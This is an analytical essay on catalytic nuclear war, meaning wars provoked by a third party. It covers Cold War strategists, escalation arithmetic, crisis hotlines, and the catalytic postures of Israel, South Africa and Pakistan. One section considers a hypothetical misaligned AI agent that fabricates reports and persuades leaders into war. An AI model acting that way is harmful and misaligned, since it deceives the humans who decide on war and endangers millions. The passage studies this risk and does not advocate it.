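# Catalytic nuclear war: could an AI be the third party that provokes it?

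## What is a catalytic nuclear war?

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two other states. The idea dates from the first decades of the Cold War, when American strategists worried that a small nuclear power might provoke one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, B and C, have quarrelled for years over a stretch of coast. A third party, A, has no nuclear weapons and never fights either state's army, but it causes an explosion that kills several hundred people in one of B's ports and arranges for the first clues to point to C. B's leaders, already sure that C means them harm, blame C and bomb the naval base from which they think the attack came. C's leaders know they did nothing, so they see the bombing as unprovoked and strike back. The fighting spreads, and after some days one of the two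 governments fires its nuclear missiles because it is afraid of losing them.

A is the catalyst, which may be a state, an armed group or an AI, the case taken up at the end of this section. A's provocation is an act, or a false report of one, meant to make a state, B, strike its rival, C. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which C provokes B by its own behaviour. Scholars have not agreed on what the word means either. *Playing With Fire*, a theoretical paper on how crises escalate, starts from the complaint that there is no clear conception of what it means to provoke.

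### The comparison with chemistry

A chemical catalyst speeds up a reaction and remains unchanged afterward. Hayes (2018) notes in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that tiny amounts are often enough. Strategists applied both features to war. The third party does something small compared with the war that follows, and it survives while two larger powers ruin each other. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces the name to the idea that the third party is left unscathed.

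Chemical catalysts also speed up only those reactions that could happen without them, and this property fits at least as well. On that reading, A can provoke a nuclear war only if B and C already have the weapons, a quarrel and some reason to expect the worst of each other. The same explosion in the port of a state without enemies would lead to a police investigation rather than a war.

The comparison is weaker on the catalyst's safety, because fallout crosses borders and B or C may find out who was behind the explosion. A catalyst may hope to survive, but the definition does not require it, so an armed group whose members expected to die in the war would still be a catalyst.

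Herman Kahn's *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960) lists catalytic war last among five ways a war could begin and gives the usual definition, in which a third party deliberately starts a war between the two major powers. Kahn then offers a broader definition that covers any use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations or widen a conflict. The broader definition fits the First World War, which Serbia and Austria set off, but it would also fit much of ordinary alliance politics, and it loses the element of deliberate provocation.

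The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) applies the term to a different scenario, in which a state uses nuclear weapons first because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence or that of an ally it has firmly promised to defend. No outsider tricks anyone in that scenario or in a catalytic posture. A catalytic posture is a small nuclear state's plan to use its weapons to draw in a larger power on its side, usually without firing them. Such a state wants a patron's help and has little reason to hide its own part, whereas the catalyst in the invented case depends on hiding it.

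### Accident, drift and deliberate attack

Catalytic wars can be distinguished from other kinds by who wanted them. In a deliberate attack, B's leaders knowingly start a war with C because they want it or think it the least bad choice open to them. In an accidental war, nobody wants it. The National Academies define accidental nuclear war as the result of an unintended mishap, and use a separate class, "misinformed" nuclear war, for cases where leaders act on wrong information, for instance by launching missiles on a false warning. Kahn counted false alarms as accidents. A catalytic war resembles a misinformed one in that B's leaders act on false information, but in a catalytic war someone has deliberately planted it.

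Inadvertent escalation is harder to separate from catalytic war. Escalation is a rise in the scale or kind of violence in a conflict. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008) adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes inadvertent escalation from deliberate and accidental escalation. In inadvertent escalation, both sides choose their actions but do not intend the result.

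Kahn described how this could happen with nuclear forces. One side gets an ambiguous warning and takes a precaution. The other side reads the precaution as preparation for an attack and takes one of its own, which the first side reads as confirmation of its original fear. After enough rounds, neither can easily stop. This can happen without a third party, but a third party could start it. In the invented case, A has nothing more to do once B has bombed the naval base, because B and C then escalate to nuclear use on their own. A catalyst therefore only has to bring two states to a point from which they might reach nuclear use by themselves.

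These distinctions are clearer to a historian than to a leader in the middle of a crisis. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) grouped "mischief" by a third party with false alarms and misunderstandings, which is right from the leader's point of view. Whether B's leaders are looking at a meteor on a radar screen or a planted report, they have to judge whether C is attacking. False alarms are therefore good evidence about how officers and leaders respond to a misleading signal, though they are no evidence that an outsider could produce one at will.

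Schelling also insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." History gives him some support. An analysis from the think tank CNAS (2024) finds few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation, and many of leaders holding back. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes. This makes a catalytic war harder to provoke, because A can only try to get B's leaders to order a war, and leaders have often declined to do so even after real provocations.

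### Outsiders and states that attack themselves

A false flag is an act arranged so that someone else gets the blame. The explosion in B's port is a false flag by an outsider, but in many of the best-known historical cases, a state staged an attack on itself. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet army shelled Mainila, a village on its own side of the Finnish border. Moscow blamed Finland and invaded four days later.

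The Soviet leaders already wanted a war and used the shelling to justify it to others. A catalyst has the harder task of deceiving the leaders themselves, who command the army, receive the intelligence reports and have the most to lose from a mistake. The long list of staged pretexts is therefore weaker evidence for catalytic war than it first appears.

Some cases fall in between. In September 1931, a group of Japanese officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria without the knowledge of the government in Tokyo, and the army used the explosion as a pretext to seize the region. This faction did drag its own government into a war, but the officers were insiders with troops at hand, so they could act on the pretext without waiting for anyone in Tokyo to believe it.

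### Who decides, and how fast

A state's top leaders usually make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Subordinates can order their use only if the leaders have delegated the authority or lost control of the weapons. The National Academies note that delegation may strengthen deterrence but raise the risk of an unauthorised nuclear war, which a subordinate starts without direction from above. Johnson mentions the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines as people who might hold such authority in advance. Either way, only a few people's beliefs directly affect the decision: those of the leaders, perhaps a few commanders, and the officers and advisers who tell them what has happened.

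Some of what they hear comes from the early warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that detect and assess a possible missile attack. Schelling described the main parts as they were taking shape in 1960. They were radar and satellites with infrared sensors that detect missiles while their engines are still burning. The system's military purpose is to give a state a few minutes to launch its missiles and aircraft before incoming missiles destroy them on the ground.

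He wrote that a state able to react within fifteen minutes faces an awful choice every time it thinks it has a warning. Its leaders could start a nuclear war by launching on a false alarm, but if they wait and the attack is real, they may have nothing left to launch. The same pressure can lead to preemption, which is striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. The pressure grows because each side knows that the other feels it too and may act on it. Forces that can survive an attack reduce it. A state with missiles in submarines or hardened silos can wait for better evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty launch.

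Most provocations set no such deadline. A bomb in a port or an assassination doesn't reduce B's ability to strike back a week later. The public may be furious, and a government may fall if it looks weak, but taking days or months over attribution (establishing who carried out the act, and with what confidence) usually does B little military harm. The delay hurts the catalyst because it gives investigators time to find inconsistencies and C time to deny the charge and offer proof.

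So a provocation is most dangerous when it makes leaders believe that missiles are on their way or soon will be, which is easier during an existing crisis. Johnson expects leaders at such times to assume the worst about the rival, to be less rigorous about attribution and to feel more tempted to preempt. This is plausible, but he supports it with psychology and invented scenarios, and the restraint that leaders showed in 1962 is some evidence against it.

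### The five links

A catalytic nuclear war has never happened, as Johnson says, so nobody can work out how often attempts succeed. Even for inadvertent nuclear war in general the figures are guesses. Hayes reports estimates between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year and adds that they have no objective basis. What can be examined is the sequence of steps. A catalyst needs five links to hold:

1. Something happens, or a report says that it has happened, that would give a state reason to strike.
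2. The leaders of that state believe it.
3. They blame their rival for it and not the catalyst.
4. They retaliate against the rival with military force.
5. One of the two states uses a nuclear weapon.

A sequence like this is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 32 chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The 50% figure is made up, and the real odds surely differ a great deal from step to step.

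A crisis that makes B's leaders quicker to believe a report also makes them quicker to blame C and more willing to retaliate, so estimates based on calm periods would understate the danger during a crisis. A catalyst that fails without being identified can also try again.

The last two links may happen in a single step. If B's leaders think a nuclear attack is already under way, they may order nuclear retaliation, and that one decision completes the chain. After a bombing or a cyberattack, the two links are clearly separate steps, because B has many ways to hurt C without nuclear weapons.

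Real events usually test only some links in the chain, and each event is evidence about those links alone. If a government believed a forged report for an afternoon and then did nothing, the second link held and the fourth failed. An air raid on the wrong suspect would show that the third and fourth links held, but it would not test the fifth. If a duty officer refused to believe a false alarm, the second link failed.

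### An AI as the catalyst

Suppose A is an AI with no access to missiles, launch codes or the networks that carry launch orders. It can only influence what people believe and decide, through what it writes, shows and says to them or gets others to do. Could it provoke a war between B and C?

In a catalytic war, a human with full authority gives the launch order, but for false reasons. Keeping a human in charge of every launch decision is the usual remedy for the more familiar danger of a computer taking control of the weapons, but it would not be enough to prevent a catalytic war.

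Johnson argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made catalytic nuclear war plausible, though many had considered the idea unworkable. In his scenarios, however, a state or an armed group provokes the war, using AI as a tool to do so faster or more cheaply. An AI acting as the third party on its own account would need two things that a human catalyst with good AI tools does not. It would have to be an AI agent, a system that uses software tools and the internet to carry out long tasks by itself. It would also need a reason to provoke a war, and the case that people worry about is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

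Both possibilities are weakest at the later links. Fabrication and persuasion bear most directly on the first three, where a catalyst has to produce a report, get leaders to believe it and direct the blame. B's leaders must then choose force over an inquiry or a protest, and one of the two governments must choose nuclear weapons over its other options. An AI could try to influence those choices too, but it would be working against the strongest reason for caution, the prospect of nuclear retaliation.

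## Why did Cold War strategists fear it, and why did most think it unlikely?

Around 1960, American strategists pictured the catalyst as a new nuclear power. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Strategists called the states that might follow "Nth countries" because nobody could say how many there would be.

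The worry recurs throughout *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* that included Kahn's essay on the arms race. Paul Doty's chapter on the smaller powers drew on a 1958 study by scientists for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They judged that twelve countries, including France, could soon build nuclear weapons on their own and that eight more could follow shortly. The twenty ranged from Belgium and Switzerland to India, Japan and China. In 1960 Britain and France were the only states besides the superpowers that had nuclear weapons with which to set off a Soviet-American war. If every country on the list had built them, there would have been twenty-one such states.

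Doty thought that the fewer people who could launch nuclear weapons, the less likely it was that someone would. He also expected leaders without a superpower's responsibilities to be more willing to use the weapons over something trivial. He warned that if the weapons kept spreading, "the attacked might not even know the attacker".

An anonymous attack is the most catalytic form of the Nth-country problem, but the spread of nuclear weapons can also hinder a catalyst. If a nuclear bomb had destroyed an American city in 1960, the president would have suspected Moscow at once, since hardly anyone else could have done it. With twenty more nuclear states, more governments could have attempted such an attack, but the president would also have had more suspects to rule out before retaliating.

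Schelling, an economist at Harvard, noted in 1960 that novelists had been more explicit in public than analysts about how such a war might begin. He summarised the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*: the Albanians bomb Naples, someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv, British and American gestures at Cairo lead to the bombing of Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling found this perhaps too easy, because in the novel Russia and China are planning a war anyway. He argued that an accident or a piece of mischief is not hard to imagine, but that the steps from there to a war are much harder to trace.

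Doty doubted that a small nuclear force, such as a few French bombs loaded onto obsolete, vulnerable aircraft, would do much for its owner. A small country that used such a force against a superpower would bring devastation on itself. He also thought it unreasonable to expect that a few bombs could guarantee American involvement in a crisis, although the risk that someone might try would be destabilising. But a force too weak to deter a superpower may still be able to provoke one, because a deterrent has to survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage, while one explosion might be enough for a provocation. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, had taken part in the conference that prepared the *Daedalus* issue. A year later, his essay *Nuclear sharing* (Wohlstetter, 1961) brought the debate to a wider readership in *Foreign Affairs*. It discussed the problem of NATO and the "N+1 country",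 the next state to get the bomb.

### Kahn's five routes to war

Kahn put catalytic war last on a list of ways a war could start, which he said was roughly in his own order of probability. Accident came first, followed by the "rationality of irrationality", calculation and escalation.

He ranked accidents first only because he thought everything else was even less likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of an accidental war was more than 1 in 10 a year. Even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory, since a country that lives with that risk indefinitely must expect a war eventually. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one war within fifty years is about 40 per cent.

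Kahn used the "rationality of irrationality" to mean the logic of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight will win, unless the other has done the same. Two governments can end up at war this way over an issue that neither thinks is worth a war, because each committed itself believing the other would give way.

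War by calculation begins when a government concludes that fighting is the least bad of its choices. In Kahn's example, American bombers depended on about fifty home bases. If the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles, it could aim six at each base, and if each missile had an even chance of working, any one base would have 1 chance in 64 of surviving. Kahn put the chance that no base would survive at better than even. On his assumptions it is about 45 per cent, which is still high enough to alarm the United States. Kahn also counted preemption as war by calculation, since each side may be right that the other is afraid.

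His example of how preemption could begin resembles a catalyst's provocation. An American submarine fires missiles at the United States by accident, and its captain manages to warn Washington before they land. Soviet officers see the explosions, don't know where the missiles came from and may decide that waiting is too dangerous. Even if they know no Soviet submarine was involved, they may doubt the Americans will take the time to find out. Washington knows the Soviet Union is innocent but can't be sure what Moscow has seen or concluded. It may feel pressed to strike before it has finished explaining the accident.

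An explosion caused by a third party could produce the same predicament. American leaders might correctly conclude that Moscow was not involved and still fear that Moscow expected to be blamed. A third party could therefore provoke a war without convincing either side that the other was guilty, as long as each thought its rival might blame it and attack.

Kahn admitted that it was hard to give a plausible reason why a war would escalate when everybody had an interest in controlling it, but he noted that almost everyone thought it could happen.

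Kahn acknowledged that these categories overlap. Catalytic war overlaps with all the others, because a provocation can lead to war only through a misread warning, a preemptive strike, a contest of wills or a fight that escalates. In ranking it last, Kahn was therefore judging how often a third party would try to provoke a war and how far it would get. If the other four dangers increased, a third party would be more likely to succeed.

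### The ambitious power and the desperate one

The catalyst people usually discussed was an ambitious power, ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world, that hoped the top two would destroy each other and so move it up two places. Kahn reported that this was not considered plausible, and gave two reasons.

The ambitious power would be running so great a risk that he found it difficult to believe any government could decide to do it and carry it out. More important, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting forces, with many points at which to stop before deciding on all-out war. A third party would then find it much harder to start one than people often imagined. He did not rule out that a state could succeed if it tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

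His argument relied on a forecast that nuclear forces would react slowly, which came only partly true. Both superpowers put missiles into submarines, where they could wait out an attack, but both also kept land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Many of the safeguards against catalytic war therefore depended on officers and leaders who would hesitate, ask for confirmation or refuse.

The argument from risk depends on what the catalyst has to lose, and a desperate nation has less to lose than the ambitious power. Kahn thought a desperate nation, one that believed only a wider war could solve its problem, was a "much more likely and important" catalyst. If India were losing a war against China, its leaders might conclude that an American attack on China and Russia would save them, and that any way of bringing it about was as good as any other. Or if China were hard pressed, perhaps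 over Formosa (Taiwan), its leaders might tell Moscow that they were going to strike the United States the next day and that the Russians might as well join in, since the Americans would hit Russia anyway.

The Chinese leaders in this example threaten an ally with the consequences of its alliance, without deceiving anyone, much as a small state might when it plans to draw in a patron. India's leaders could use deception, because Kahn allowed them any method that worked. He conceded that both stories might seem implausible as he told them, but he believed one could devise better ones.

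Kahn's broader definition, which includes the First World War, rests on the same combination of alliances and pressure to act quickly. He wrote that the side that mobilised first in 1914 was likely to win, so even a defensive Russian mobilisation set off a German one. He compared this with the fear that a badly designed, quick-reacting nuclear force might respond to a rival's precautions as if they were an attack.

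Kahn's argument from risk is weaker when leaders are desperate, because those who expect to lose their country anyway may accept a gamble that a secure government would refuse. The case against catalytic war then depends mainly on how the two larger powers behave after an incident.

### When striking first looks safer than waiting

If decisions cause war, as Schelling remarked, governments have to constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents. He therefore treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence, though a harder one than usual. Deterrence normally works by making war look worse than peace, but in a bad enough crisis, a government may no longer believe that peace is possible. It then compares a war that it starts with a worse war that the enemy may be about to start, and attacking first begins to look safer.

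Schelling made the comparison in words, but it can be put as simple arithmetic. Take the rivals B and C again. Let S stand for what B would lose if it struck first and W for what it would lose if C struck first. Let p be the chance, in the minds of B's leaders, that C is about to attack. Striking costs S for certain. Waiting costs W if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p × W. Striking first looks better when

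p × W > S, or in other words when p > S / W.

Suppose S is 30 and W is 100, so the threshold is 0.3. B's leaders would then prefer to strike first if they put the chance of an attack by C above 30 per cent, even if they thought C would probably do nothing. Now suppose C moves most of its missiles into submarines and hardened silos, where a first strike would miss them. C could then retaliate heavily whatever B did, so S rises to 80 and the threshold to 0.8. B's leaders would now prefer to strike first only if they put the chance of an attack above 80 per cent.

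Weapons suited to a first strike have the opposite effect. If C acquires missiles accurate enough to do B more damage in a surprise attack, W might rise from 100 to 150 while S stays at 30, which would lower the threshold to 0.2. Schelling saw this as a dilemma, because many of the things that make it more dangerous to attack a country also make it more dangerous to wait for that country to attack.

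The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how convincing a catalyst's false evidence would have to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds B's leaders had given to an attack by the strength of the new evidence. That strength is the ratio of the evidence's probability if C were about to attack to its probability if C were not. The table shows the ratio that would bring B's leaders exactly to the threshold.

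| Believed chance of attack beforehand | Vulnerable forces (threshold 0.3) | Survivable forces (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent, in calm times | 42 | 396 |
| 20 per cent, in a crisis | 1.7 | 16 |

In calm times, and with survivable forces, B's leaders would need evidence almost 400 times more likely to appear during a real attack than without one. A planted report seems unlikely to meet that standard once officers began to check it. In a crisis between states with vulnerable forces, an ambiguous signal would be enough. On these figures, being in a crisis matters more than having vulnerable forces, but different figures could easily reverse that.

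Real leaders don't calculate like this, and most of what the formula leaves out favours waiting. A leader may learn something by waiting an hour, whereas striking guarantees a war that might never have happened and makes the leader responsible for it. Kahn ranked this kind of war low in likelihood because he expected decision makers who were consciously in control of events to hold back from pressing buttons and accept the risk of waiting.

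By contrast, a belief that war is bound to come sooner or later raises p even on a quiet day. Schelling admired the thriller *Red Alert*, in which an American general who holds this belief tries to force his own government into striking first.

Because survivable forces make both sides less hasty, Schelling distinguished systems that are prone to accidents from systems that are prone to accidental war. Some critics claimed that keeping part of the American bomber force in the air at all times would cause more accidents. Schelling was willing to suppose they were right, but airborne bombers would be safe from a surprise attack, so their commanders would be under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Proneness to accidental war is what matters to a catalyst, which can cause any number of incidents without starting a war if nobody feels compelled to respond quickly.

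### Pool's case for escalation

Ithiel de Sola Pool disagreed with Kahn's ranking, which put escalation fourth. In *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961), he complained that strategists concentrated on surprise attack and added accidental and catalytic war, and sometimes escalation, as afterthoughts. He considered escalation "by all odds, the most important case".

He reasoned that neither superpower could hope to prevent unacceptable damage from the other's retaliation, so neither was likely to use its strategic weapons unless it felt in overwhelming danger. He thought such danger would arise, if at all, during a smaller fight.

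Pool then proposed that a fight tends to escalate until one more step would leave the losing side even worse off. The loser usually makes the choice, since the winner has little reason to change a fight it is winning. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb the Chinese airfields in Manchuria, although doing so might have turned the war in its favour. Pool thought this was exactly why the Americans held back. If the bombing had worked, the Soviet Union would have had to respond, perhaps by bombing American bases in Japan. If it had been only a show of anger with no military effect, Moscow might have responded only with protests and propaganda.

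This account suggests that a catalyst relying on outrage would struggle. A provocation may make a government furious, but under Pool's rule fury matters less than whether one side is losing something it can't accept losing. A catalyst would have to start a fight that went badly for one side, and that side would then have to see an advantage in escalating.

He also thought the last step unlikely. Even if the superpowers fought a limited nuclear war in Europe or Asia, he expected both to avoid firing on each other's homelands if they could. He was less sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, and left the question open.

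Some states would be easier to provoke than others. Pool compared each side's forces to a ladder on which each higher rung is a more violent kind of war. Missing rungs at the top help by limiting how far a war can escalate, but gaps in the middle are dangerous. A state with nuclear weapons and a weak army has few options between giving in and using those weapons, and a rival who knows this may be tempted to destroy them first. For this reason, Pool wanted the United States to build up its conventional forces. His advice adds to Schelling's, because missiles in submarines give a government time but not a milder way to respond.

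Pool pointed out that a side may escalate because it thinks it is losing, even if it is not. He added that a side might also escalate because it expects the other to do so. A third party could manipulate either belief, and would have more opportunity to do so when the balance was close. Pool expected both sides to read the situation the same way when one had an obvious advantage.

Pool thought that even improbable wars had to be taken into account. He compared the danger of all-out nuclear war to that of a prisoner who knows he will die some day in the next week, but not which day. The prisoner will probably survive today, but the one-in-seven chance that he won't is bound to govern what he does. The strategists treated catalytic war in much the same way. They thought it unlikely, but some of them still recommended expensive changes to the forces and to crisis procedures that would have made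 it even less likely.

Confidence seems to have grown after the Cuban missile crisis, at least at RAND. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Bernard Brodie noted how hastily Moscow had backed down and judged that accidental war was possible but less probable than some people supposed. He considered it entirely reasonable to assume that leaders could usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack. That assumption is good for accidents, because the government responsible wants to explain what happened and has the records to do it. It is weaker for a catalytic war, because the third party wants the attack to look deliberate and the blamed government may know no more than the victim about what happened.

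Catalytic war remained a small subject of study. Kobe (1962) published an eighteen-page paper on it, *A theory of catalytic war*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. More than twenty years later Henry Rowen, another participant in the 1960 *Daedalus* conference, wrote a chapter on it for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a book on avoiding nuclear war. The owls of the title feared a loss of control more than weakness or belligerence. *Of Hawks, Doves*, a newspaper article by the book's editors, Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1985), recommended better procedures for civilian control of nuclear weapons and far better preparation of top leaders for nuclear crises. Both recommendations follow Schelling's advice to work on how leaders decide whether to go to war as well as on preventing accidents.

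### Hotlines and notifications

The strategists of 1960 also wanted the superpowers to be able to talk. In his Daedalus essay, Schelling wrote that the two had a common interest in not being drawn, provoked or panicked into war by a third party, whether or not the third party intended it. This interest did not require them to trust each other. He suggested that they agree in advance on who would contact whom in an emergency, and that each work out what evidence it could offer and what it would demand.

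He went further and proposed stationing some Russians at strategic points around the United States. If the Americans needed to prove that they were not preparing an attack, these observers could check and report home through channels that Moscow trusted. They would have to be in place already, because there would be no time to choose, brief and transport them once a crisis had begun. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, had made a similar suggestion in a speech that February.

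Schelling also worried about the end of a crisis. Forces on full alert deter an attack, but they are also well placed to launch one if the other side relaxes first. Two governments might agree the emergency was over and still not know how to stand down. He thought they should prepare a schedule for standing down together.

Governments took up part of this programme. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. The same duty applied if warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Of the provisions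 in these agreements, the one on unexplained incidents comes closest to addressing catalytic war, because neither government could explain an explosion that a hidden third party had caused.

The 1973 agreement on the prevention of nuclear war committed the United States and the Soviet Union to consult urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another state, seemed to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. They also had to consult if a dispute among other states threatened to cause a nuclear war between the two of them. Kahn's imaginary war between India and China would have fallen under this provision.

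The last of the Cold War arrangements came from a 1982 proposal by three American senators, Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson. Hermann recounts in a discussion of crisis stability that George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed an agreement in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres gave officials a permanent channel for notices about missile launches and similar events, while the hotline remained reserved for the leaders.

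A message is of limited use against a catalyst. If B accuses C of an attack, C's leaders will deny it whether they are guilty or innocent, so B learns almost nothing from the denial, and its ratio in the table is close to 1. A message is more useful when B can check its contents, such as where C's forces are and what they are doing. It also helps a good deal in Kahn's submarine case, where B already knows that C is innocent and needs to tell C so before C panics. Schelling's observers would have supplied evidence that an accused government could not simply make up, but none of the four arrangements provided for them.

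## Have smaller states or armed groups drawn larger powers into a conflict?

In October 1962 Fidel Castro came close to acting like the desperate third nation that Kahn had described in Daedalus two years earlier. He expected an American invasion of Cuba and wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that if it came, Moscow must not let the United States strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev took this as a call for a Soviet first strike and rejected it. He did not consult Castro before agreeing to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

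Castro could only plead with the Soviet Union, because the nuclear weapons in Cuba were Soviet. A small state with its own nuclear weapons can also make its patron fear what it might do with them.

### How a catalytic posture works

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, called this strategy a catalytic posture in his book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), which covers China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. McAllister, Coe and colleagues debated the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (2015).

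The small state builds a few bombs, or the parts for them, and usually keeps quiet about it. If an enemy threatens to overrun the state, it lets the patron know that it may use them, for example by threatening a nuclear test. The patron has interests in the region and doesn't want a nuclear war there, so even if it doesn't care enough about the small state to fight for it, it sends arms, presses the enemy to stop or, in the extreme case, sends its own forces.

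The signal has to change the patron's mind about whether nuclear weapons might be used. A patron that thinks nuclear use is out of the question will ignore it, and one that has always thought it possible will learn little from it.

Narang found that a catalytic posture does little to deter attacks. Alexandre Debs, one of the reviewers, wondered why a state with a patron would then always choose it, and suggested that it was less burdensome than the alternatives. A state that plans to retaliate by itself needs an arsenal that can survive an attack. A state that threatens to use nuclear weapons first against an invading army runs the highest risk of having to do so. Narang agreed that states with a catalytic posture give up some deterrence to avoid these burdens, and gamble that the patron will protect them.

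### Israel in October 1973

Israel's conduct in the 1973 war is the most closely studied case. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli positions along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Within a day they had taken the canal's east bank and driven back Israeli counterattacks. *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) draws on almost a year of archival research and interviews to examine whether Israel then readied its nuclear weapons and, if so, why.

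The main account of the Israeli debate is second-hand. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, recalled what Galili had told him about a meeting with the prime minister, Golda Meir, probably on 7 October. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, proposed preparing a demonstration of the "nuclear option". Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, objected, and Meir sided with them. *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014) quotes an earlier interview in which Azaryahu described the proposal as a threat or a test explosion to warn the Arabs. If that is right, Dayan wanted to frighten the enemy rather than bring in a patron.

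The journalist Seymour Hersh gave a more dramatic account in *The Samson Option* (1991), in which the meeting took place on 8 October and the ministers decided to arm the weapons in case of total collapse, to tell Washington and to ask for supplies. Yuval Ne'eman, an Israeli physicist, denied that the ministers had decided to deploy the arsenal or that American aid was connected to the arsenal.

William Quandt, who worked on the US National Security Council staff during the war, remembered intelligence that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. He did not know what warheads they carried, but thought conventional ones would have made little sense. Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft said they had received no such report, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, could not recall one.

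Colby and colleagues trusted Quandt. They concluded that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear forces early in the war, but as a precaution and not as a signal to anyone. They thought the news reached senior Americans but did not significantly affect their decisions.

Raz suspects that Quandt confused two events. On 17 October an American satellite found Soviet Scud missiles in the Nile Delta. The Israeli chief of staff responded by deploying a Jericho battery without camouflage, so that Soviet satellites would see it and Moscow would tell Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president. Quandt's confusion would explain why no other American official remembered an earlier alert, but this explanation depends on a guess about his memory. On this account, the only well-attested signal of the war was meant for Egypt.

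The United States did send Israel arms in a large airlift. Alexander Montgomery, another of Narang's reviewers, counts this as a success for the catalytic posture, but neither reconstruction of the alert supports the idea that an Israeli signal caused the airlift. Quandt had no evidence of blackmail, but he thought the Americans' knowledge that a desperate Israel might turn to its nuclear weapons created a kind of pressure by itself. Israel's arsenal may therefore have helped bring about the airlift without anyone moving a missile, though it is hard to see what document could show how much it helped.

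Sadat drew the United States in more deliberately than Israel did, and he had no nuclear weapons. He wanted to recover the land Egypt had lost in 1967 and had concluded that Washington would not help him while Egypt looked beaten, so he started a limited war in 1973 to break the deadlock. According to the journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave, who interviewed him that spring, Sadat expected to lose militarily but win politically. Egypt lost thousands of soldiers, but the United States then mediated, and Egypt had recovered the Sinai by 1982.

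The war also brought the superpowers into a confrontation. On 24 October, as the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to Egypt, the United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert, only the fourth such alert in history according to Foreign Policy (2019). The Americans were reacting partly to an apparent radiation reading from a Soviet freighter, which they took, almost certainly wrongly, as a sign that it was carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. The war between the superpowers' clients brought them closer to a nuclear crisis than any known plot by a third party has, although neither client had set out to make the superpowers fight.

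### South Africa and Pakistan

South Africa had the clearest plan for drawing in a larger power, but never carried it out. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. He said the government had intended to tell one or more major powers about the bombs in confidence if the country's position became desperate, hoping they would intervene.

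Narang told McAllister and colleagues that leaders in Pretoria believed the Americans would "come running" if South Africa came under attack and threatened a nuclear test. Leaders in Washington were less sure. Andrew Coe noted that Narang had admitted the chance of a rescue may have been only slightly above zero. If that counts as having a reliable patron, Coe argued, then China, France and India had one too. Narang replied that leaders in those three countries did not believe they had such a patron, whereas the South Africans did. His reply is a fair defence of his theory about why states choose a posture, but it doesn't show that South Africa's would have worked.

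The United States, Pakistan's patron, had better reasons to help, since it had armed the Afghan resistance through Pakistani territory during the 1980s. In early 1990 an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir raised fears of a war between India and Pakistan. In May President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals, and the crisis eased soon afterwards.

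Historians disagree about why Washington acted. Hersh reported in 1993 that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons and aircraft to carry them, but American diplomats who had served in the region at the time disputed this. If the diplomats are right, Bush may have acted out of a general fear of war between two states that could build nuclear weapons, without any particular signal from Pakistan. Narang counts the crisis as a failure of deterrence because India moved troops anyway, while Montgomery calls it a political success because India did not invade. Montgomery's argument holds only if India would otherwise have invaded, which nobody has established.

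Pakistan's success, if it was one, did not last. In October 1990 Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so American law required him to cut off most aid. The weapons that had drawn Washington's attention thus also helped to distance it from Pakistan. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, dates Pakistan's change of posture to 1998, when it began to rely on the threat of using nuclear weapons first if India attacked with conventional forces.

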